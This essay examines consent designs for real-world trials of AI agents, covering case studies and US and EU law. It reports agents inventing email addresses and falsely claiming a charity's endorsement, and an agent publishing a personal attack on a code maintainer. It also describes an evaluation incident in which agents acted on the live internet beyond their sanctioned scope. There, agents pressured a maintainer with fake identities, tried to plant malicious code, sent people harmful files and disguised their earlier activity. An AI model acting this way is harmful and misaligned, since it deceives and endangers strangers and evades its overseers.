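# Consent designs for testing AI agents on members of the public

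## How strangers become part of tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by sending an email, filling in a form, placing an order or changing a piece of software. It reads the result of each action and continues from there. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison describes agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Developers can test many of an agent's abilities in closed settings, such as mock websites or private networks that outsiders don't see. Others are hard to test that way. Running a shop, for instance, consists largely of dealing with suppliers, staff, customers and officials, and a simulation depends on its designers' guesses about how those people behave. So some organisations give an agent a real shop to run. An agent trial is a test in which an AI agent deals with people outside the laboratory, many of whom have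 never agreed to take part.

In 2026 the San Francisco startup Andon Labs put an agent nicknamed Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that human baristas make the coffee while the agent oversees almost everything else, from hiring to stock. The agent ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. After ordering mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the sketch for revision. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, found the anecdotes entertaining but the experiment unethical, because it took time from suppliers and police who had not opted in.

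A trial of an AI agent can affect users, targets and bystanders. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a venue for a retirement party. The agent emails the manager of a hall, who asks an assistant to check dates and prices, and the assistant loses an hour. The person planning the party is the user, for whom the agent works. The manager is a target, a person the agent deals with directly (the word implies no hostility). The assistant is a bystander, whom the trial affects although she never deals with the agent. The user chose to use an agent and can stop. The manager can at least see the email and ignore it. The assistant may never learn that an agent was involved, and the people running the trial may not find out that it affected her.

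### What ordinary consent asks for

Research on people normally starts with informed consent, which has five parts. Disclosure means the researchers tell a person what the study is for, what will happen and what could go wrong. Understanding means the person has grasped this, which a signature does not prove. Voluntariness means nobody, such as an employer, pressures the person. Decision means the person explicitly says yes or no, so silence does not count. Withdrawal means the person can leave later without penalty.

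Several of these consent requirements are harder to meet in tests of agents. A doctor testing a pill can describe the pill, but a researcher testing an agent can describe only its task and limits, not exactly what it will write to the hall manager, because the trial is partly meant to find that out. Withdrawal is also less reliable in practice, because if the manager replies "please stop", the reply goes to the agent and has no effect unless the agent complies or a person reads its mail.

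An ethics committee, usually called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews research on people before it starts. The committee weighs the risks against what the study could teach, looks at how the researchers will ask for consent, and can demand changes or refuse approval. It has more room to relax consent requirements when the study poses minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations.

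The minimal-risk standard gives some odd results when applied to agents. Anyone with a public address gets unwanted messages, so one more from an agent and the assistant's lost hour both fall within the risks of daily life almost by definition. But the standard concerns risk to the individual participant, and an agent can send hundreds of messages in a fortnight. A committee that considered only the harm to each recipient would approve them all. Low risk also doesn't address the objection of a person who simply does not want to be part of an experiment.

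Some studies need firmer consent than others. Bit by Bit's *Informed consent*, part of a textbook on social research in the digital age, rejects the rule "informed consent for everything" in favour of "some form of consent for most research". It quotes the philosopher Nir Eyal, who holds that the need for robust consent grows with how risky an intervention is, how controversial it is, and how "conflicted and unsupervised" the practitioner is. Eyal was writing mainly about medicine, but applied to AI agents, his last condition suggests that a company testing its own product without outside supervision needs firmer consent than a supervised team running the same trial.

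### Why researchers sometimes do not ask

Telling people about a test can change the behaviour the test is meant to observe. A hall manager who has read an information sheet knows that a machine wrote the email and that researchers will read the reply. The manager might answer faster than usual, try to trick the agent, or delete the message. The study would then measure how managers treat a machine when they know researchers are watching, rather than how they treat a booking request. Disclosure can therefore lower a study's ecological validity, the degree to which behaviour in the study matches behaviour in the ordinary setting it is about. The size of this effect has to be measured case by case.

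Pragmatic trials in medicine raise a similar problem. These are randomised trials that doctors run inside ordinary care to learn what works in practice. Doctors might randomly assign patients one of two common drugs and try to leave the rest of their treatment unchanged. A long consent interview departs from ordinary care, and the patients who sit through it may differ from those who decline. Organisers of agent trials similarly want to know what happens in a normal working week, when people are busy with other things.

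Social scientists have faced this conflict for decades. In field experiments on discrimination, they send employers applications from invented candidates who differ in, for example, sex, and compare the replies. An employer who knew about the study would presumably take care not to discriminate, so the researchers don't ask for consent or tell employers about the study. Bit by Bit counts at least 117 such experiments in 17 countries. It also gives the researchers' defence, which depends on four grounds together: the harm to employers is limited, the benefit to society is great, other ways of measuring discrimination are weak, and people already expect some deception in hiring. Researchers at the University of Zurich also gave realism as a reason for not telling members of a Reddit forum that they were testing AI-written arguments on them.

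Limited harm is the hardest ground for an agent trial to establish. In a discrimination experiment, the researchers write the applications and know what each employer will open, whereas in an agent trial the agent writes the message, may choose the recipient, and may follow up in ways that nobody planned. If the agent chooses the recipients, the team cannot list everyone whose consent it would need beforehand, even when asking would not spoil the results. Bit by Bit discusses a similar difficulty with Bitcoin users, many of whom are anonymous, and suggests trying to contact a sample of them. A team whose agent will contact hall managers could at least ask a sample of them whether they would mind.

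Unlike a drug, an AI agent may also behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. Consent notices and obliging volunteers could make them look like one, so a trial can lose ecological validity because both the people and the agent behave differently than they would outside it.

### The four settings of a consent design

A range of procedures falls between full consent and none, and they are easier to compare when broken into the same parts. A consent design is the researchers' choice, fixed in advance, of whom to ask, when to ask, what to tell people, and what a refusal changes. An explanation improvised after a complaint is therefore not part of the design. The table compares ordinary consent with five alternatives.

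| Design | Whom the researchers ask | When | What they tell people | What a refusal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary informed consent | Each participant | Before the study | The purpose, procedure and risks of this study | The person stays out |
| Broad consent | Each participant | Before, sometimes long before | The range of future studies, without the details of each | The person stays out of the whole range |
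| Agreed deception | Each participant | Before, with a full explanation afterwards | That the researchers will withhold or misstate some facts | The person stays out |
| Deferred consent | Each participant, or in medicine often a relative | After enrolment | What has already happened and what would come next | The person's part ends and the data may go, but what has happened stands |
| Waived consent | An ethics committee, and no participant | Before the study | Often nothing beforehand; sometimes an explanation afterwards | Participants usually get no chance to refuse |
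| Gatekeeper permission | Someone entitled to protect a group's interests, such as a forum moderator | Before the study | The plan of the study, told to the gatekeeper | The researchers stay out of the group; one member's objection may change nothing |

Researchers can combine these designs, for instance by getting a moderator's permission and explaining the study to every member afterwards. Asking each participant beforehand works for users and for targets whom the researchers can name in advance, but not for bystanders such as the hall manager's assistant. Deferred consent could reach her if somebody traced her. Otherwise, a bystander's only protection is a committee or gatekeeper deciding on her behalf.

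### Three tests without a consent design

The AI Village is an experiment that Sage, a non-profit, has run since April 2025. A group of agents, each with its own computer and email account, pursues goals that the operators set, and anyone can watch online. On 25 December 2025 the goal was to do "random acts of kindness", and the agents began sending thank-you letters. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's public logs to reconstruct how one of the letters reached Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike wrote that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. Other recipients included the programming-language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, and the Carpentries, an educational charity.

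The email to Pike named the AI Village and ended with a notice that he was interacting with an AI system, that the project publishes all conversations by default, and that he should not share anything private. It did not explain what the operators hoped to learn or offer him a way to opt out. He was already part of the experiment by the time he could read the notice.

An earlier round of emails had gone worse, though less publicly. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Village recounts how its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached a person. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. Two employees of one charity, Heifer International, each replied to a different agent and declined the agents' tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits.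 The agents then told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool, and in some versions that Heifer was deploying it worldwide. Nobody had asked Heifer about taking part in research, so declining the tool was the only form of refusal open to it.

The fabrications in the AI Village emails are also a reason not to leave disclosure to the agent being tested. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced a message whose sender introduced itself as an autonomous agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. According to the message, the agent had to follow three rules, one of which forbade it to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. The message disclosed more than Pike learned about the trial he was in, but the description came from the agent being tested.

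After Pike's complaint, the operators told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison that they should probably have done so when the agents first began writing to organisations. He thought the time lost was small, and said that agents need contact with the real world to test how well they handle real tasks. Tom Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* also quotes him as saying that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important". Both points may be right, but neither explains why Pike in particular should have been part of the test.

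The operators later adopted the stricter rule now in force, which Binksmith describes in *How the AI Village works*. An agent must submit the recipient and text of any approach to a real person, and the operators approve it only if it offers that person substantial value. They introduced the rule because the agents often overestimated how valuable their messages would be to people, or didn't consider this at all. Agents can reply without approval to people who write first. The rule probably spares strangers a lot of bad email, but it has a downside for a project whose operators otherwise "strongly avoid intervening". It is still not a consent design in the table's terms, because the operators judge the recipient's interests themselves and the recipient has no say before the message arrives.

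In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. Matplotlib's policy required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show they understood the change, according to a passage by Shambaugh quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name.

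The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account, reproduces the statement. The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an agent.

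Those odds matter less for the question of consent than they might seem to, because on any of the three readings Shambaugh learned that he had been part of an experiment only when the operator said so, after the damage. The defence of the discrimination studies would not cover this case either. The harm was personal and public, and Matplotlib's policy already barred unattended agents, so the setting's norms were clear. Here, too, refusing made matters worse for the person who refused, since the attack was a response to the rejected code.

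The operator reports telling the agent "you should act more professional" once the criticism came in, and left it running for six days after the article appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize". Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on GitHub, the platform that hosts Matplotlib's code, has since gone inactive.

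In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, unintentionally exposed members of the public to AI agents during a cybersecurity exercise. Its staff ran the exercise 122 times, with seven models, on simulated networks. They left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, some of them directed at real people. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them to run harmful code.

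The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The activity began on 25 July and AISI's security staff noticed it on the 28th, so for about three days the evaluators did not know that their exercise had turned into an agent trial. They shut down every run within an hour of the alert. They then informed GitHub, worked with it to notify the users the agent had approached, and contacted other affected parties. They could not say how far the agent had treated the exercise as fiction, so the episode is limited evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

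AISI has since tightened its rules. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, new monitoring will flag or block stray actions during evaluations, and extra checks will make sure that a task can be solved by the intended route. AISI is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR, an independent evaluation group. Containment is the right place to start for a test that was never supposed to involve the public, but it does not settle what an evaluator owes a stranger whom an agent reaches anyway. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A person in that position cannot withdraw by telling the agent no, and needs some way to reach the people who run it.

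## Who counts as a research participant and what the law requires

In the United States, whether researchers must ask for consent depends on whether the study has any "human subjects" as defined by the Common Rule, the regulation that most federal agencies share for research on people. If an agent trial has no human subjects, the team needs neither consent nor a committee's permission to go without it.

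### The definition, clause by clause

Stanford University's *Human Subject* gives the current definition. A human subject is a "living individual" about whom a professional or student investigator "conducting research" either (1) obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person and then uses, studies or analyses it, or (2) obtains, uses or creates identifiable private information.

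The words "living individual" leave out organisations. When the AI Village agents asked charities to adopt their benefits tool, employees wrote the replies, but the replies were about the charities' plans. Review boards commonly distinguish between asking people about themselves and asking them about their employer. For example, the Saturday price of a hall is information about the hall, but how the manager reacts when an agent haggles is information about the manager.

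The investigator must also be "conducting research". Federal rules, as Marshall University words them for its researchers, define research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that adjusts its booking agent until customers stop complaining is probably not doing research in this sense, but it probably would be if it put the agent through 500 bookings to publish a success rate. Leaving an agent to run and telling it to answer its critics, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did, is hardly a systematic investigation, even though the operator spoke of a social experiment.

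The older version of the rule, as posted on the legal reference site FindLaw, defines interaction to include communication, and intervention to include manipulating a person's surroundings for research purposes. The current version keeps both meanings. An agent's email is plainly communication, and the objection that the agent wrote it, not the investigator, is weak. A polling firm's automated calls are still the firm's calls, and a team that gives an agent a task and an email account has likewise decided that the agent will contact someone.

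A person can become a human subject under the private-information route even if the agent never contacts them. Suppose the user lets the agent search her mailbox for the guest list, and the mailbox holds a friend's message about an illness. The friend expected only the user to read it. If the researchers then study agent logs that contain the message, they have obtained identifiable private information about the friend, so the friend is a human subject. The interaction route does not require the information to be private or identifiable.

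### The argument that only the model is under study

Developers' best argument for skipping consent rests on the words "about whom." An agent evaluation measures whether the agent books the hall, stays within budget and tells the truth. On this view, the hall manager is part of the test environment, like the booking form on the hall's website. The investigators learn about the model and nothing about her, so the trial has no human subjects.

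This is a fair reading of the rule for some trials. If the researchers record only whether a correct booking appears in the calendar, and discard the correspondence, they hold almost no information about the manager. Similarly, someone testing a car in traffic needs real drivers on the road but doesn't study them.

The argument that a study is only about the agent fails when the agent's score also measures what people did. If an agent wins a discount from 60 per cent of hall managers, that figure is also the share of managers who gave one. A persuasion score likewise counts people who changed their minds, and a deception score counts people who believed something false. Researchers who want to know why the agent failed with the other 40 per cent will read those managers' replies and look for what they had in common, and they are then analysing information about individuals.

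This argument is also hard to reconcile with developers' usual reason for testing outside the laboratory, which is that simulations cannot reproduce how real people respond. If a trial is run to observe those responses, developers can't easily claim that it collects nothing about the people who give them. The traffic comparison partly answers this objection, since a team can need realistic conditions without analysing them. But the team then has to limit what it logs and reads, and most evaluators of agents want to keep full transcripts.

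Even if the argument is sound, it determines only whether the Common Rule applies. It doesn't change the effect on people such as the assistant who loses an hour checking dates.

### Two studies that boards placed outside the definition

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an outsider could get security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by hiding them in small fixes that looked useful. They used invented names to email these patches to the volunteers and professionals who maintain the kernel. Once a maintainer responded favourably, they planned to reveal the flaw and supply a correct patch so that the bad code would go no further. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a social challenge study, which exposes people or systems to the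 harm it investigates.

The researchers themselves decided that this was not research on people and approached the university's ethics committee only after the experiment. The committee agreed and issued an exemption letter. The researchers' published defence was that they had studied the patching process, not the behaviour of individuals, and had collected no personal information. The developers make the same argument about studying the model. The researchers' defence has the same weakness, because the patching process consisted of maintainers reading patches, and the result depended on whether they noticed the flaw.

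The maintainers saw the study as an experiment on them. In April 2021, after more faulty patches arrived from the same research group, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman barred contributions from the university and began removing earlier ones. The group said the new patches came from a separate project, but by then few people believed it. Kernel developers had to recheck several hundred past contributions, most of which were sound. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

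As Sen and colleagues report, the affair prompted calls for new ethics boards in computer science, and the conference set up its own research ethics committee. After a university committee found that no consent rule applied, the kernel project wrote its own guidelines. These let researchers study public records freely but require explicit agreement from individual developers before anyone experiments on their behaviour.

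Later in 2021 Ross Teixeira and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton and Gunes Acar of Radboud University studied how websites handle privacy law. European and Californian law lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. The team used software to email websites under invented names and ask how they would process such a request. Some of the messages cited the Californian statute and its 45-day limit for a reply. Princeton's ethics committee had determined that the study was not human subjects research. This fits the distinction between questions about a person and questions about their employer, because the emails asked about the websites' procedures.

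Many of the websites were one-person hobby projects, so they had no procedures. Some of their owners thought the email was the first step in a lawsuit and sought legal advice, although the Californian law does not apply to most small sites. Others suspected fraud. After an outcry in December 2021, Mayer apologised. The team stopped the study, told recipients they could ignore the email, and promised to delete the replies. The definition the committee had applied did not change.

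The Princeton–Radboud study is the closer precedent for an agent trial, because software sent the messages in bulk and the senders could not tell whether a recipient was a corporate legal department or a hobbyist. In both cases, the committee based its decision on what the researchers wanted to find out. The recipients were angry about what the messages had made them do, which is not part of the definition of a human subject.

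### Targets and bystanders in research ethics

Other definitions depend on how the research affects the person. The Ottawa Statement, a set of 2012 guidelines for trials that randomise whole groups, counts someone as a participant if the researchers deliberately manipulate that person's environment, regardless of what data they collect. Under that definition, the Linux maintainers and the website owners were participants, and so is the hall manager. Her assistant is still not a participant, because the researchers did not deliberately manipulate the assistant's environment.

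Medical ethicists have discussed bystanders most in relation to infection research. In 2017 an expert panel advised United States health agencies on whether researchers could deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. Volunteers could consent for themselves, but they could pass the virus to a sexual partner, and it can severely damage a fetus. The panel advised against such studies for the time being, partly because of this risk to people outside the studies, whom the volunteers' consent would not cover.

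Medical researchers usually limit bystanders' exposure, since they can rarely identify every bystander and ask for consent. Sen and colleagues list monitoring to keep a pathogen from spreading beyond the participants, and telling participants about the risk to others when asking for their consent. AI developers could adopt both measures. To contain the agent's effects, they could cap its outgoing messages and have a person read them before they are sent. They could also tell users, before they agree, that their agent may take up other people's time. The comparison with medicine is weakest on predicting who will be affected, because epidemiologists know roughly how a virus spreads, while an agent may choose for itself whom to write to next.

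Some harms fall on a group. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, discusses Whitfield's argument that political field experiments can wrong collectives by overriding their right to decide things for themselves. Matplotlib had already set a policy on code from unattended agents, so the operator of MJ Rathbun arguably wronged the project as well as Scott Shambaugh. Linnet Taylor argues more broadly, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), that regulators can no longer assume an experiment affects only a single, visible group. Taylor was writing about the release of generative AI to society at large, where it is hard to say who is outside the experiment. This is easier to determine for an agent trial, provided somebody records whom the agent contacted.

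### Research that escapes review

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or sponsors, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It doesn't cover a startup that tests an agent with its investors' money, even if a university doing the same thing with a federal grant would need months of review. Some other requirements apply regardless of funding, but most private agent trials fall outside those too. Drug and device trials come under separate rules, many universities review all their research, and a Maryland law extends the federal standards to all research on people in the state.

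Mollen considers four possible reasons for treating private and academic research differently, and doubts all of them. Private research might be less risky, but a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian, who was a bystander. The conditions might differ, but both kinds of research take place on ordinary streets and websites. The goals might differ, but universities also develop products and companies also do research out of curiosity. Finally, academics might have special professional duties, as doctors do. Mollen objects that this would put the heaviest demands on whichever profession was most willing to accept them, but concedes that the objection is inconclusive.

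Mollen's paper also argues that when one partner in a project needs approval and another does not, the partners can give the sensitive part to the one that doesn't. Facebook once changed the share of positive and negative posts that some users saw, to find out whether the mood of their own posts would change. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the results. Because Facebook had already collected the data, Cornell's ethics committee decided that no review was necessary. Mollen does not accuse the Cornell researchers of evading review, but others could deliberately use the same arrangement to do so. This would be easy with agents, because a company could run the agent and give the transcripts to a university.

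The best case for treating companies and academics differently comes from the legal scholar Michelle Meyer, who points out that companies change their products all the time without asking anyone. If a company may give a new feature to all its customers tomorrow, it is odd to require consent when it first tries the feature on half of them to see whether it does harm. Rules that burden the test but not the launch would give companies a reason to launch untested products. Supporters of the status quo can add that there is little evidence that ethics review prevents harm, as Mollen acknowledges. Mollen also notes, quoting the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, that equal treatment could mean exempting academics.

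Meyer's argument works well for users, who chose the product and can stop using it, but it is much weaker for people who are not customers. The AI Village would not ordinarily have sent Rob Pike a thank-you letter, so its operators could not say that they were only studying something that would have happened to him anyway. If the law is to exempt some tests, the sensible line is therefore between users and everyone else, but United States law draws it according to who funds the research.

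Some companies set up their own review committees. Mollen says these usually lack three features of academic review: an outsider imposes it, researchers cannot opt out of it, and it can stop a study. The AI Village's current rule requires its operators to give approval before an agent contacts a stranger, so they can stop an email. But the operators imposed the rule on themselves and can drop it when they like.

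### High-risk tests under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the duties depend mainly on what an AI system is for. Article 60 of the AI Act covers tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. High-risk systems include those for employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. An agent built to select job applicants would therefore be high-risk, while one that books halls or sends thank-you letters would not. Mona's hiring for the Stockholm café comes close to the high-risk employment use.

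*Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article as legislators adopted it in 2024, sets out the conditions for such tests. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must send a test plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may normally treat the plan as approved. The test may last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it. The provider must report serious incidents and is liable for damage under ordinary law.

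Another condition is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The drafters probably had in mind software that ranks applicants or scores loans, where a person can discard the output. An agent can cancel a booking, but some of its actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that someone has since read. A provider would have to block those actions or have a person approve them.

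Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*, people must consent before the test, after being told its aims, how long their part will last, what inconvenience it may cause, and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. They must also be told that they can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason. The provider must document the consent, give the person a copy, and supply contact details for itself or its legal representative. Those contact details would have helped the people in the AI Village and MJ Rathbun cases, who could complain only to the agent.

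It is less clear how many people these rights protect. The Act defines the subject of a test as a natural person who participates in it. That surely includes a job applicant whom the agent interviews, but it may or may not include a former employer whom the agent phones for a reference. If it does, she must agree in writing before the agent calls her; otherwise, Article 61 does not protect her.

A provider may test a law-enforcement system without consent if asking for consent would prevent the test, neither the test nor its outcome harms the people involved, and the provider deletes their personal data afterwards. This exception does not cover other systems, so a company testing a hiring agent cannot skip consent on the grounds that applicants would behave differently if they knew about the test.

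The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended these rules. Article 60 now also covers AI in products under certain EU safety laws, and a new Article 60a lets member states authorise tests for a further group of products, including machinery. The regulation also postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not affect Articles 60 and 61, which are in a different chapter and have applied since 2 August 2026.

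The postponed part includes the article that classifies systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no hiring agent is formally high-risk until December 2027 and that Article 60 therefore has nothing to apply to. The company also has little reason to volunteer for a supervised test when it can put the same agent into service without meeting the high-risk requirements. The strictest consent rule for agent trials may therefore have little practical effect for another year.

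### The duty to reveal an AI, and the exclusion for research

Article 50 covers many more agent trials, because it does not depend on a system's risk level. If an AI system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate, which must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". If a provider cannot predict whether an agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

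Providers must give the notice no later than the first interaction. For email, the guidelines' example is an AI label at the top of the message, whereas the notice to Pike was at the end. Neither a line in the terms and conditions nor a vague word such as "assistant" is enough. Providers may omit the notice where it is obvious that the person is dealing with an AI, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The grace period covered only the marking of AI-generated content and ended on 2 December.

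A notice of this kind is not consent, because the provider does not have to tell the hall manager that she is in a study or give her a way to leave it. She learns only that an AI is writing to her and on whose behalf. The provider does not have to notify her assistant at all, because the duty covers only direct interaction with the agent. The duty also lapses when a person properly reviews the agent's message and sends it as their own, so a team that adds this step to protect the public may no longer have to tell people about the agent.

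Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The European Commission gives the example of researchers who build a conversational system to test whether people can tell it from a human. The researchers need not reveal that it is an AI, but research-ethics standards and data-protection law still apply to them. If anyone also puts the same system into service for another purpose, the duty to reveal that it is an AI applies again.

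That proviso matters for agents because most research teams build them by adding their own instructions and tools to a commercial model. The resulting agent may exist only for the study while the model inside it serves millions of customers, and the guidelines do not make clear whether such an agent is "specifically developed" for science. A team that studied an off-the-shelf agent would have a weak claim to the exclusion.

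Another exclusion in Article 2 covers research and testing before a product goes on the market, but the European Commission says it does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore disregard the Act when it runs its agent against mock websites, but not when the agent deals with real hall managers.

### Data protection and bot-disclosure laws

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act. A manager's name, work address and replies are personal data. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using such data, so the GDPR does not by itself require consent to an agent trial. A company will often rely instead on its legitimate interests, and a university on its public task. A recital to the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also treats consent to take part in a test as separate from consent to the use of one's data.

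Under the GDPR, a team that finds the manager's address online and writes to her must tell her, with the first message at the latest, who is using her data, why, and where it came from. The team can withhold this if telling her would seriously impair the research. But that exception covers only data from other sources, and the GDPR has no equivalent for data the team collects directly from her, such as her replies. A university that is exempt from Article 50 of the AI Act under the research exclusion may therefore still struggle to keep its study secret. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

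American bot-disclosure laws are narrower. California's, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it. As enacted, the law covers public-facing websites and applications, so it probably doesn't apply to an agent's private email. It also requires an intent to mislead, which would be hard to prove against someone who never thought to mention the AI.

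Utah and Maine have laws about businesses that use AI to talk to consumers. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, generally requires the business to disclose that it is using AI if a consumer clearly asks. Maine's law, also from 2025, requires a notice if a reasonable consumer might otherwise believe they were dealing with a human. But in many agent trials, the agent is the customer and the human works for the business. A hall manager answering an agent's enquiry is not a consumer, so laws like these give her little protection.

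A stricter federal rule applies to agents that telephone people. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which generally forbids using an artificial voice to call a mobile phone without the recipient's prior consent. Congress passed that law in 1991 to restrict automated sales calls, but it may be the strictest consent rule in the country for voice agents, and it applies to private companies.

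### Which designs each regime allows

The Common Rule requires ordinary consent by default, but an ethics committee can waive or alter it for studies that meet set conditions, including minimal risk. This allows agreed deception and explanations after the fact. Article 61 of the AI Act does not offer this flexibility. It rules out deferred consent because people must agree before the test, and broad consent because they must receive details of the particular test, including its registration number. Agreed deception is hard to reconcile with the duty to explain the test's purpose, and a gatekeeper cannot consent on anyone else's behalf.

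| Regime | Consent designs it allows | Main limit for agent trials |
|---|---|---|
| US research with federal money | Ordinary consent; waived or altered consent with a committee's approval | Covers only people whom the definition counts as human subjects |
| US private research | Any design, or none | Disclosure laws for some bots; prior consent for many AI voice calls |
| EU tests of high-risk systems | Ordinary consent only, except in law enforcement | Little practical force before December 2027 |
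| EU tests of other commercial agents | Any design that reveals the AI at first contact | No duty to say that a study is under way |
| EU systems built solely for research | Whatever the ethics committee accepts, including concealing the AI | GDPR duties to inform people about their data |

Gatekeeper permission can accompany any of these, but it generally cannot replace any individual consent the regimes require. None of the rows includes the manager's assistant. Under each regime, researchers may take up an hour of her day without asking her or telling her afterwards, unless they obtain private information about her.

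## How asking for consent changes the results

When the rules let researchers choose, their usual scientific reason for not asking for consent is that asking would distort the results. For *Stakeholders' views on the ethical challenges of pragmatic trials investigating pharmaceutical drugs*, Kalkman, van Thiel and colleagues (2016) interviewed drug companies, academics, regulators and patient representatives, and heard two versions of this argument. One was that patients behave differently when they know they are in a trial, and the other was that the patients who agree to join may not be typical. Some bioethicists were wary of both, and one wondered whether a waiver of consent sometimes "just acts as an excuse for the sake of convenience".

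Asking for consent can introduce two kinds of error, which are easier to address separately. Selection error arises when people who agree to take part would react differently from people who refuse. Awareness error arises when people react differently because of what the researchers have told them. A study can have either error without the other, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### The arithmetic of the two errors

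Suppose a team wants to know whether an AI agent that books halls gets more discounts when it gives a reason for wanting one. The agent asks some hall managers for a discount with a reason and asks others without one. The effect is the share of managers who grant the discount when given a reason, minus the share who grant it when not given one.

Let p be the share of managers who would agree to take part if the team asked them. Let c be the effect among those managers and n the effect among the rest. The true effect across all managers is the average of c and n, weighted by the size of each group:

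true effect = pc + (1 − p)n

A team that studies only the managers who agree will measure c. Subtracting the true effect from c gives the selection error:

c − pc − (1 − p)n = (1 − p)(c − n)

Refusals seriously bias a study's results only if many people refuse and they would have reacted differently from those who joined. When 95 per cent of managers join, a few unusual refusers make little difference. The results can still be accurate when only 10 per cent join, if the other 90 per cent would have reacted in the same way.

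Suppose knowing about the study changes the measured effect by an amount a. The team then finds c + a, and its total error is (1 − p)(c − n) + a.

Here a is the change in the difference between the two groups of managers. If the notice makes every manager more generous by the same amount, discounts rise in both groups, the difference stays the same, and a is zero. If a team reports a plain success rate instead, that rate includes the effect of the extra generosity.

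In one example, 40% of people consent (p = 0.4). The effect is 0.10 among those who consent (c) and 0.04 among those who don't (n), and awareness of the test changes the measured effect by −0.03 (a). The true effect is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points. The team measures 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, or 7 points. Selection raises the result by 3.6 points and awareness lowers it by 3, so the two nearly cancel and the team's estimate is only 0.6 points too high.

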